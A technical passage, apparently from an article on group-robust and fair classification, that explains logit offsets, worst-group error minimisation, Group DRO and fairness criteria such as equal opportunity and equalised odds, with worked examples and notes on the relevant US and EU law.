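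The same provision forbids adjusting the scores or otherwise altering the results on those grounds, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by replacing a separate threshold with the equivalent offset. The text makes no exception for adjustments that reduce a disparity or make the predictions more accurate. It does not mention age or disability, which other statutes cover, and it does not address whether training a model with a group-dependent loss counts as altering the results of a test. That case is less clear than a separate threshold because the final model applies one cutoff and does not take the attribute as an input.

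Credit law has a similar effect through a broader prohibition. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A lender that approved women and men at different scores would be treating them differently by sex, so lenders could not use the thresholds tested on the credit card data for ordinary US lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring home loans. Most lenders would therefore lack this information even for choosing thresholds or training with a group offset.

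Regulation B treats age differently, letting a statistically sound scoring system use it as a predictor as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing liability for disparate impact (neutral rules with unequal effects) from the regulation. The proposal would not make separate cutoffs lawful, because they treat groups differently.

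The EU's AI Act addresses the use of sensitive data to correct bias, but not the cutoffs set for each group. Under Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not share them, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

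These conditions are easier to meet with an offset in the training loss or a retrained last layer, which need the attribute only during development, than with group thresholds. A threshold for each ethnic group would require the ethnicity of every new person for as long as the system is in use. Equality law still determines whether the system may treat people differently when it makes a decision, because Article 10(5) does not authorise this. Sex and age are not special categories under EU data protection law, so a provider does not need the Article 10(5) exception to process them.

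Many useful attributes, such as the make of a mammography machine, are not personal characteristics. Lotfinia and colleagues cite another example from chest radiography, in which Lotter chose separate thresholds for images taken from the front and from the back. This reduced a difference in missed diagnoses between race groups, and applying the rule did not require knowing any patient's race.

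## How large the offsets must be to minimise the worst group's error

The log-prior offsets minimise the average of the class or group error rates, while minimising the highest one usually requires different offsets.

### The average and the maximum

An example with two classes shows the difference. Each input is a single number x, normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1 in class +, and with mean −1 and variance 4 in class −. The log-prior rule picks the class in which x has the higher density, regardless of the priors. Class − is more spread out, so its density is higher at both extremes, and the rule predicts + only when x is between −0.24 and 3.57. This misclassifies 11% of class + and 34% of class −.

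This rule minimises the average error, but a single cut at x = 1/3 has a lower maximum error. The cut lies two-thirds of a standard deviation from each mean, so it misclassifies 25% of each class.

| Rule | Predicts + when x is | Error on + | Error on − | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-prior offset | between −0.24 and 3.57 | 11.3% | 34.0% | 22.7% |
| Single cut | above 0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
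| Best offset for the maximum | between 0.25 and 3.08 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

The last row uses the log-prior rule with a further 0.61 subtracted from the logit of class +. Its error rate is lower than the single cut's on both classes, so equal error rates alone don't prove that the worst error rate is as low as possible. Classifying by coin toss would also give equal error rates, of 50%.

### Offsets for the maximum

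The highest of several numbers is also their largest possible weighted average, which one gets by putting all the weight on the highest. Let e_g(h) be the error rate of classifier h on group g, and let the weights λ_g be non-negative and add up to one. Then

worst-group error of h = max over λ of Σ_g λ_g e_g(h)

Minimising the worst group's error is like a game in which one player chooses the classifier to make the weighted error small and an opponent chooses the group weights λ to make it large. Decision theorists call the solution minimax.

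For any fixed λ, the derivation of the group offset still works, with λ_g replacing the equal weights. The best class for x is the one with the largest

Σ_a λ_(y,a) P(y, a | x) / P(y, a)

If the image reveals its attribute value a_x and the logits give the true class probabilities, this becomes

h(x) = the class y with the largest f_y(x) + log λ_(y,a_x) − log P(y, a_x)

The offset after training is therefore log λ_g − log P(g), which reduces to the log-prior offset when the λ's are equal. One can also move part of the correction into loss weights, as in Theorem 1 of Menon and colleagues.

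*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) proved the corresponding result for classes and cross-entropy. To minimise the worst class loss, a model should multiply each class probability by λ_y/π_y and rescale. To balance the worst class loss against the average class loss, it should do the same but replace each λ_y with a mixture of an equal share and a class-specific weight.

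The λ's can also be read as a class mix. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (Choi and Seo, 2025) starts from the offset that adjusts a classifier for a chosen future class mix, then searches for the mix on which the best possible classifier has the highest error rate. In the example above, that mix is about 35% class + and 65% class −.

The formula gives the form of the offset but not its size, because λ depends on how hard each group is to classify, which can't be inferred from group sizes. Choi and Seo illustrate this using the step version of CIFAR-10, in which five of the ten classes are rare. The log-prior offset is the same for all five rare classes. It raises balanced accuracy from 56.8% with standard training to 72.2%, and average accuracy on the rare classes from 17.9% to 60.9%, but accuracy on the worst class is still only 41.7%. The vector-scaling loss of Kini and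 colleagues has slightly higher average accuracy on the rare classes, at 62.0%, but lower accuracy on the worst class, at 33.6%.

### When the errors can be made equal

At the minimax solution, every group with a positive λ has the maximum error rate. If one of them had a lower error rate, the opponent could increase the weighted error by moving its weight to a group with a higher one.

With two classes and continuous scores, some threshold always makes the two error rates equal. As the threshold moves from one extreme to the other, one error rate rises from 0% to 100% and the other falls from 100% to 0%, so they must cross.

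The four groups' error rates need not be equal when the worst-group error is minimised. Suppose that the background is visible in every Waterbirds image, and that the two error rates on land cross at 16% and those on water at 10%. The lowest achievable worst-group error is then 16%. Raising both error rates on water to 16% would make all four equal but would not reduce any group's error. In the minimax solution, all the weight is on the two land groups, and any water threshold that keeps both water errors below 16% gives the same worst-group error. Choosing among these thresholds therefore requires a second criterion, such as the average error.

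Offsets can also fail to equalise the groups' errors when the classifier cannot distinguish many of the inputs. Suppose that 40% of waterbird photographs and 20% of landbird photographs are blurred and indistinguishable, and that the classifier labels all the others correctly. Labelling every blurred image "waterbird" gives an error of 0% on waterbirds and 20% on landbirds, while labelling them all "landbird" gives 40% and 0%. Labelling a random two-thirds of the blurred images "waterbird" and the rest "landbird" gives an expected error of 13.3% on both. No offset can do this, because an offset either gives every blurred image the same label or leaves the two classes tied.

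This gap appears in the theory as an inequality. Choi and Seo note that the error of the best classifier for the hardest mix can be lower than the true minimum of the worst group's error. In the blurred example, the two values are 13.3% and 20%. Randomised classifiers close the gap, but random decisions are hard to defend in medicine or hiring. Most networks give nearly every image a slightly different score, so a fixed threshold usually performs almost as well as randomising.

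### Group DRO: a search for λ during training

Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, searches for λ while the network trains. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, build on it and set out the steps. The algorithm draws a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then an example from that group. If the network's loss on the example is ℓ, the algorithm makes two updates:

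λ_g ← λ_g exp(η ℓ), then divide all the λ's by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ λ_g ∇ℓ

Here θ is the network's weights, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and η and η_θ are step sizes. The first update gives more weight to groups with high loss, and the second trains the network using the current group weights. For example, suppose four groups start with λ = 0.25 each and have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. With an exaggerated step size of η = 0.5, one update for each group changes the group weights to 0.18, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.37.

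Group DRO's algorithm draws all groups equally often, so each example's loss is effectively weighted by λ_g/P(g). The minimax rule uses the same factor, but inside a logarithm. Group DRO also sets the group weights using the loss instead of the error rate, so a group with a few confidently wrong predictions can get more weight than one with many narrowly wrong predictions.

Group DRO is weak when a large network fits every training example, because the loss then approaches zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to find. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. This raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

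### Updating λ on new examples

Another solution is to use held-out examples, which still show which group has the most errors. Following earlier work by Narasimhan and Menon, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues make two changes to the algorithm. They update λ on a small validation set and put λ_y/π_y inside the loss as a margin instead of outside it as a weight. Their method therefore searches for the minimax offset, although they apply it to classes rather than groups. The theory requires averaging the models from all rounds, but they found that the last model is good enough in practice.

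Choi and Seo object that the exponential update depends on error rates that are very inaccurate for rare classes. Their update instead ranks the classes by error, picks the M worst, and moves λ a small step towards an equal mix of those classes. In a simulation with M = 3 and 16 examples per class, the selected classes included the true worst class more than 99% of the time. But the error rates in that simulation came from a network trained in the standard way, with errors of 67% to 96% on the rare classes and at most 6% on the common ones. The worst class becomes harder to identify as the search evens out the errors.

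Choi and Seo also argue that loss weights lose their effect in large networks and that an offset avoids this. The theorem of Kini and colleagues contradicts the claim about offsets for linear models trained long enough, since the effects of both weights and offsets disappear in the limit. Choi and Seo's other precaution, which is better supported, is to train on one part of the data, update λ on the other, and use all the data only for a final round of training with λ fixed.

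### Why limited data call for larger weights

The ratio of the class priors can be too small a correction even when the aim is only to equalise two classes, as Stromberg and colleagues show for retraining a network's last layer. In their model, each class's features follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with the same variance for both classes. The important quantity is δ = d/n, the number of dimensions per retraining example. A linear classifier minimises squared error, with a loss weight of ρ on each example of the rare class, whose prior is π₊.

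With unlimited data, the errors are equal when ρ is the ratio of the priors, π₋/π₊. With limited data, they are equal at

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

For π₊ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, this is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. The table shows how the weight grows for the same prior.

| Dimensions per example, δ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight that equalises the errors | 4 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 25 | none |

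When δ = 0.2, the rare class needs a weight of 7 to have as much influence on the boundary as the common class, because the classifier overfits. When it fits an example partly by memorising its noise, the remaining error on that example shrinks, and so does the example's influence. At a weight of 7, the equations imply that the remaining error is half of what it would be on a new example for the rare class, and seven-eighths for the common class. The influence of each class is its share of the data times its weight times this factor, which gives 0.2 × 7 × 1/2 = 0.7 for the rare class and 0.8 × 1 × 7/8 = 0.7 for the common one. A weight of 4, the ratio of the class sizes, would leave the rare class with less influence than the common one.

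The formula has a solution only if δ is below 2π₊, which means the number of dimensions must be less than twice the number of rare examples. With 100 examples, 20 of them rare, the limit is 40 dimensions. Beyond the limit, the classifier can memorise the rare examples so easily that no weight gives them enough influence to bring the rare class's error down to the other class's.

Solving the equations for two classes whose centres are each one standard deviation from the midpoint gives the following errors, again with π₊ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2.

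| Method | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 48.1% | 6.5% |
| Weight of 4 | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Weight of 7 | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Discarding common examples until the classes are equal | 28.2% | 28.2% |

The larger weight lowers the worst error by 3.5 points, and discarding data is worse than either weight. With unlimited data, both classes would have an error of 15.9%, so the right weight equalises the damage from overfitting between the classes but doesn't remove it. The gain also depends on how much the classes overlap. If their centres are twice as far apart, raising the weight from 4 to 7 lowers the rare class's error only from 5.6% to 5.5% and raises the common class's error from 4.1% to 5.5%.

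Stromberg and colleagues prove that the equalising weight minimises the worst error if a larger weight always lowers the error of the class that receives it. This condition held in their simulations, but it doesn't hold in general. In the well-separated case, raising the rare class's weight from 7 to 10 slightly increases its error, because the fit becomes noisier.

They tested the formula on two image tasks. In CelebA, they classified hair as straight (21% of images) or not, and in CIFAR-10, they separated aeroplanes (9%) from lorries (91%). They trained a 34-layer network with cross-entropy, then refitted its last layer with squared error on small samples of new images, ten times for each sample size. As predicted, the best weight grew as the samples shrank. With 20 CelebA images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, which clearly lowered the worst-class error. With 1,000 images,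 the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best. On CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the best weight quite well, but a sample of 20 contained only one or two aeroplanes, so the results were very noisy.

The number of dimensions is the weak point. If it were taken as the 512 inputs to this network's last layer, even 1,000 CelebA images would be past the limit. Stromberg and colleagues instead counted the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the features, which gave 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10. They call this method rather heuristic, and a different cutoff would give a different weight.

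The result also concerns class weights in a squared-error loss, not group offsets with cross-entropy, so it doesn't imply that a log-prior offset of log 4 should become log 7. But its cause, stronger overfitting of the rare class, isn't specific to squared error. That is a reason to expect that the best offset for the worst class will often be larger than the log-prior offset.

### Tuning on validation data

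Neither the group sizes nor a general formula gives the right offsets, so most developers search for them using validation data. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that, in its simplified model of a large network, training with an offset is equivalent to standard training followed by changing the constants added to the logits. Under those conditions, offsets chosen after training can work as well as offsets used during training.

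Li and colleagues (2021) tune offsets in the loss with *AutoBalance*, which trains the network at the same time and so avoids retraining it for every value. They divide the training data into two parts. Gradient descent fits the network's weights on the larger part, using a loss with adjustable offsets and scale factors. A second gradient step uses the smaller part to adjust the offsets and scale factors to improve a chosen target, such as balanced error or a measure that compares groups. They approximate this second gradient because it depends on how changing the loss would change the trained network. Finally, they fix the loss and retrain the network on all the data.

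All such methods depend on measuring the errors of small groups. If the true error rate of a group is 25% and the validation set has 50 examples from it, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. The measured rate could easily be anything from 13% to 37%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,875 examples from that group alone.

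The highest of several measured error rates is biased upward. If four groups all have a true error rate of 25% and 50 validation examples each, the highest measured rate will be about 31% on average. Which group appears worst is then a matter of chance, and a search that adjusts the offsets in response is reacting to noise. Choosing the best of many settings biases the measured error downward. For a single group of 50, the lowest of ten independent measurements of the same 25% rate would be about 16% on average. Settings tested on the same examples have correlated errors, so the real bias is smaller, but the best setting's measured error still overstates how well the classifier will do on new data.

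Tuning one common factor, such as the τ that multiplies every log-prior, uses the data from all groups and is less affected by noise. But it gives groups of equal size the same offset, and the five rare CIFAR-10 classes needed different ones. Tuning each group's offset separately allows them to differ, but each offset is then tuned on very few examples.

### Do the average and the maximum move together?

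The distinction between maximising group-balanced accuracy and maximising worst-group accuracy would matter little in practice if raising the first nearly always raised the second. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the group shares in the training data and found that the two measures are positively correlated. They calculated how to change the shares to raise group-balanced accuracy fastest, and this usually raised worst-group accuracy too. On an artificial version of Waterbirds, repeating examples until all groups were equally large hardly changed the results. Repeating them to match the calculated shares raised group-balanced accuracy from 76.6% to 82.1%, and worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 54.1%. They say that a general theoretical link between the two measures is still missing.

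The relationship is looser across different methods. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested classifiers on five tabular datasets, including data on bank customers and online shoppers. TabPFN is a large pretrained model that classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled rows. XGBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees. GEORGE and BPA both infer groups by clustering, then give more weight to the neglected ones. The last row is TabPFN after Kim and colleagues used Group DRO with inferred groups to adapt 0.016% of its parameters.

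| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| GEORGE | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| BPA | 62.0% | 52.1% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN, adapted with Group DRO | 79.3% | 72.6% |

XGBoost and GEORGE have almost the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 17 points. BPA's average accuracy is 12 points lower than TabPFN's, but its worst-group accuracy is 4 points higher. The method in the last row improves both measures. In census data from Massachusetts, however, the same adaptation lowered average accuracy from 83.0% to 80.0% and worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%.

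The two measures tend to rise together when a single method gets better data. But the choice between methods can depend on which measure is reported, so someone who cares about the worst group should measure its performance directly.

Another test is whether learning λ is better than keeping it equal across groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracy for Group DRO and for RWG, which weights every group equally.

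| Weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (RWG) | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Learned (Group DRO) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |

Learned weights are 4 to 8 points better on three datasets. On CivilComments they are 2 points worse, which is within the variation between runs. The methods may have differed in other settings, so the weights may not explain the whole gap. Both methods put the correction outside the logarithm, so comparing them does not directly test offsets.

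### Offset methods and current alternatives

Recent comparisons rarely include a group offset, so the table compares results from different papers. It sets the logit correction of Liu and colleagues, the offset method with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds so far, against SSA, PDE and *ProME*. SSA and PDE are among the nine earlier methods that Jo and colleagues compared with their own extension of Group DRO, none of which uses a log-prior group offset. SSA infers the missing group labels before training, and PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and expands it in stages. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network without group labels, saves several versions during training, and refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data before choosing one.

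| Method | Group labels for training images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Logit correction | No | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| SSA | No | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| ProME | No | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| PDE | Yes | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Extension of Group DRO | Yes | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Logit correction comes within three points of the best result on both datasets without using group labels for the training images. ProME has higher accuracy on both, but it also uses validation group labels to fit the final classifier, while logit correction uses them only to choose settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025), which changes the logits differently, also reports the highest worst-group accuracy for its method in its own Waterbirds comparison.

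These small differences are hard to interpret, partly because Waterbirds contains labelling errors. Three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger change than most of the gaps between methods in the table.

The final correction can also hide differences in training. In one experiment, the ProME team divided the training images into easy and hard ones, using either the network being trained or a separate, fixed network. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with the first approach and 69.0% with the second before they refitted the last layer, and 90.3% and 90.6% afterwards. Much of the difference had been in the last layer, as Menon and colleagues argued, so a method's accuracy before correction is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

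An offset that depends only on class helps much less. DistPFN adjusts TabPFN's class probabilities at prediction time to account for a change in class proportions. In tests by Kim and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy averaged 46.6% over the five collections, compared with 47.9% for unmodified TabPFN. On census data where training and test examples came from different states, DistPFN reached 65.1% and TabPFN 64.2%.

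No choice of λ helps if new members of a group differ from those in the training data. To test this, Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training images wore no glasses and those in the test images all did. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, and that of PDE fell from 91.0% to 56.3%. Their own method reached 72.1%. During training, it shifts each example's internal features in the direction that increases the loss, by a short distance proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group. Rare groups therefore get a wider margin, much as they do under the rule of Cao and colleagues.

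## Fairness definitions that constrain group error rates

Minimising the worst group's error limits how badly a classifier can do on any group, but the groups' error rates can still differ. Most fairness definitions for classifiers instead require some rate to be equal across attribute values, for example for women and men. An offset that achieves one of these aims can work against the other.

### The definitions

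Fairness papers usually define a group by attribute value alone. Here a group is defined by both attribute value and class, so the attribute values A and B each contain two groups, positives and negatives. Suppose a lender predicts which applicants will repay a loan, and the positives are those who would repay. Let e(+, a) be the share of positives with attribute value a that the classifier rejects, and e(−, a) the share of negatives with that value that it accepts. The true positive rate for a is then 1 − e(+, a), and the false positive rate is e(−, a).

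- Equal opportunity: e(+, A) = e(+, B).
- Predictive equality: e(−, A) = e(−, B).
- Equalised odds: both of these equations hold.
- Equal overall accuracy: e(A) = e(B), where e(a) = P(+ | a) e(+, a) + P(− | a) e(−, a) is the error rate among everyone with attribute value a.
- Minimax group fairness: choose the classifier with the smallest value of max(e(A), e(B)).
- Demographic parity: P(accept | A) = P(accept | B).

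*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez and colleagues, 2020) proposed the minimax criterion. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gave provably convergent algorithms for that criterion and allowed groups to overlap, so that women, older people and older women can be protected at once. When each group is a combination of attribute value and class, the minimax criterion amounts to minimising worst-group error.

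Unlike the other definitions in the list, demographic parity constrains decisions rather than errors. Hardt and colleagues criticise it because a lender could satisfy it by accepting good applicants from A and random ones from B, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the share of people who repay differs between A and B, whereas equalised odds always allows one.

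### An example with unequal scores

Suppose each applicant has a single score. Negatives' scores follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in both A and B. Positives' scores follow N(2, 1) in A and N(1, 1) in B, so the score separates the classes better in A. Each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the applicants. The lender accepts everyone above a cutoff, which may differ between A and B.

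| Rule | Cut for A | Cut for B | Positives rejected (A, B) | Negatives accepted (A, B) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut for each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 15.9%, 30.9% | 15.9%, 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Equal opportunity, one choice | 1.33 | 0.33 | 25.1%, 25.1% | 9.2%, 37.1% | 24.1% |
| Equal opportunity, most accurate | 1.21 | 0.21 | 21.4%, 21.4% | 11.4%, 41.8% | 24.0% |
| Predictive equality, most accurate | 0.79 | 0.79 | 11.4%, 41.8% | 21.4%, 21.4% | 24.0% |
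| Equalised odds, most accurate | two cuts and a coin toss | 0.50 | 30.9%, 30.9% | 30.9%, 30.9% | 30.9% |

Demographic parity can hold even when every error rate differs between groups. The first row satisfies it, since the lender accepts half of each group, but the error rate for B is twice that for A, both among applicants who would repay and among those who would not.

The true positive rates are equal whenever A's cut is one unit above B's. With cuts of 1.33 for A and 0.33 for B, the lender accepts 75% of the positives in each group, but it accepts 37% of B's negatives and only 9% of A's. The worst-group error rises from 31% to 37%, and it rises to 42% with the most accurate pair of cuts that equalises the true positive rates. Cuts of 1.5 and 0.5 would also equalise these rates and would keep the worst-group error at 31%. But they would leave B's results unchanged, nearly double the share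 of A's positives that the lender rejects, and raise the average error to 24.8%.

The first row also has the lowest possible worst-group error, because no cut for B can bring both of B's error rates below 30.9%. Any cut for A between 0.5 and 1.5 would give the same worst-group error. Diana and colleagues resolve such ties by looking for the classifier with the lowest average error among those that keep every group's error below a chosen limit, which gives a cut of 1 for A. The limit can also be set above the minimax value if a small increase in the worst-group error greatly reduces the average error.

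### Deriving the offset for equal opportunity

The most accurate classifier under one of these constraints usually applies a different probability threshold to each attribute value. Earlier researchers had proved this for some definitions without giving the thresholds. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derived formulas for these thresholds under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, and extended the theory to equalised odds.

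For equal opportunity, let η_a(x) be the true probability that an applicant with score x and attribute value a is positive, and let p_a = P(+, a) be the share of all applicants who are positive and have value a. Accepting an applicant with score x and value a instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of errors by (1 − η_a) − η_a = 1 − 2η_a and raises the true positive rate for a in proportion to η_a/p_a.

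To enforce the constraint, add a Lagrange multiplier t, which acts as a price on the gap between the two true positive rates, and minimise

average error + t (TPR_A − TPR_B)

where TPR is the true positive rate. Accepting the applicant lowers this total when

1 − 2η_a(x) + s t η_a(x)/p_a < 0, with s = 1 for A and s = −1 for B

Solving for η_a gives the rule

accept if η_a(x) > T_a, where T_a = p_a/(2p_a − s t)

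At t = 0, both thresholds are 50%. As t increases, the threshold rises for A and falls for B, so the gap TPR_A − TPR_B never grows. A simple search therefore finds the value of t that closes the gap.

As before, a threshold T corresponds to an offset of ln(T/(1 − T)) in the training loss, with the opposite sign after training:

−ln(T_a/(1 − T_a)) = ln(1 − s t/p_a)

In the example, p_a is 0.25 for both attribute values, and the gap closes at t = 0.085. The thresholds are 60.2% for A and 42.7% for B, which correspond to cuts of 1.21 and 0.21. The offsets after training are −0.41 for A and +0.29 for B, and their exponentials are 0.66 and 1.34. Under the constraint, the lender therefore treats rejecting a good applicant from A as equivalent to 0.66 bad loans, and rejecting one from B as equivalent to 1.34 bad loans.

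The other formulas have the same structure. For predictive equality, the share of negatives q_a = P(−, a) replaces the share of positives, and the threshold is (q_a + s t)/(2q_a + s t). For demographic parity, the threshold is 1/2 + s t/(2P(a)) (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024, *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*). That paper also shows that estimating the thresholds from limited data can add to the error. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) also covers equal overall accuracy.

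*FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) instead builds the thresholds into the training data by flipping some labels at random before standard training. In the example, its formula would relabel 17% of A's positives as negative and 13% of B's negatives as positive. A model that learned the altered probabilities exactly would have the same cuts of 1.21 and 0.21 at its ordinary 50% threshold.

### How this differs from the log-prior offset

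The log-prior group offset depends only on group sizes. In the example, positives and negatives are equally common within each attribute value, so the offset leaves the cuts at 1 and 0.5, and the 15-point gap in true positive rates remains. If only 10% of B's applicants were positive, a correct model would give B's applicants lower probabilities, and the offset would add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to their positive logits. That would move B's cut back to 0.5 and leave the same gap.

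The offset for equal opportunity depends on how well the score separates the classes, which the log-prior offset ignores. It also depends on group sizes, but in a different way. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to A, and half of the applicants in each group are still positive. The log-prior offset again changes nothing. The most accurate cuts for equal opportunity become 1.03 for A and 0.03 for B, so A's cut hardly moves and the lender accepts 49% of B's negatives. Errors in B add little to the average error, so making nearly all the adjustment there meets the constraint with the least loss of accuracy.

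This is a drawback if the constraint should protect B and if loans harm borrowers who cannot repay them. Minimising group-balanced error instead of average error under the constraint would return the cuts to 1.21 and 0.21.

The constraint can be approximate. Zeng and colleagues let the user choose the largest acceptable gap, and they prove that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. With equal group sizes, reducing the gap from 15.0 to 7.3 points adds 0.16 points to the average error, and closing the rest adds another 0.47 points. The loss of accuracy can also be modest on real data. In the paper on demographic disparity, Zeng and colleagues used census data to predict who had a high income. When they reduced the permitted difference in positive prediction rates from 14 points to zero, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.1%.

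These rules need each applicant's attribute value at prediction, and US employment and credit law largely forbids using sex or race in this way. The theory of Zeng and colleagues also covers classifiers that cannot use the attribute. In the example, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity without using the attribute accepts only applicants who score between 0.27 and 2.73. It has to reject the highest scorers because most of them come from A. The true positive rate is 73% for both A and B, but the average error is 33%, and the lender turns away the applicants most likely to repay.

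### Equalised odds and the coin toss

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because one cut per attribute value has to match two rates at once. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut. In the example, the curve for A lies above the curve for B except at the two ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one. At a false positive rate of 31%, for instance, the true positive rate is 93% for A and 69% for B. So no useful pair of cuts gives equalised odds.

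Hardt and colleagues use randomisation to satisfy equalised odds. They allow two score thresholds for each value of the protected attribute. The classifier accepts everyone above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. Each group can then reach any combination of true and false positive rates between its ROC curve and the diagonal, which represents random guessing. Equalised odds can therefore hold at any point in this region that lies under both groups' curves.

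In the example, every such point lies on or below B's curve, so A has to do worse than its score allows. The lowest average error is at B's best cut, where both error rates are 31%. One way to bring A to this point is to reject scores below −0.27, accept scores above 2.27 and toss a coin for the rest, which decides about 60% of A's applications by chance. Applicants from A with scores of −0.2 and 2.2 get the same coin toss, although their chances of repaying are 8% and 92%.

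Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, found the same problem in real credit scores. Under the randomised rule, a white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, although the risk of default was only 3% higher than at 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance of a loan, which no white applicant could get. Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with one that rises smoothly with the score. This removes the sudden jumps and still equalises the error rates, but some decisions remain random.

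Randomisation is unnecessary when the two groups' ROC curves coincide, even if the groups need different thresholds to reach the same point. This happens if, within each class, A's scores have the same distribution as B's scores plus a constant, and the constant is the same for both classes. Subtracting that constant from A's scores, an ordinary offset, then gives equalised odds exactly.

Error rates alone cannot show whether a difference in scores between groups is unfair. Hardt and colleagues proved this by constructing two cases in which a model of loan repayment gives group A higher scores. In the first, the scores are higher because the model uses the protected attribute itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the model uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to be higher in A. Both cases have the same joint distribution of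 outcome, attribute and score, and the same offset achieves equalised odds in both. Any test based only on those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both, even though many people would judge them differently.

### The levelling-down objection

In the example, equalised odds raises A's error rates from 16% to 31% and changes nothing for B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to results of this kind in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods achieve equality by making everyone worse off or by bringing the better-off down to the level of the worst-off, which they call levelling down. It arises because the definitions measure only how performance is distributed, so a loss for A counts as progress just as much as a gain for B. In their view, the field doesn't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down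 in practice. They propose judging classifiers by the harms those classifiers cause instead.

The lender could also equalize overall accuracy by making its decisions for group A less accurate. Raising A's cutoff from 1 to 2.27 would do this, but it would reject 61% of A's good applicants without helping anyone in B.

The objection applies less to equal opportunity. Compared with the best separate cuts, the most accurate version raises the true positive rate for B from 69% to 79% and lowers it for A from 84% to 79%. A's rate falls because this version also minimizes average error. The lender could instead leave A's cut at 1 and lower B's to 0. Both true positive rates would then be 84%, and the average error would be 24.4% instead of 24.0%, but the lender would accept half of B's negatives.

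Minimax group fairness avoids levelling down by design, because it minimizes the highest group error rate. If some classifier gives every group the same error rate g, then no group has an error rate above g under the minimax classifier, as Diana and colleagues point out. They add that one can construct an optimal equal-error classifier by finding a minimax one and then deliberately increasing the errors of the groups that do better. They consider these added errors especially hard to defend when nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, as when a model predicts which children are at risk of harm.

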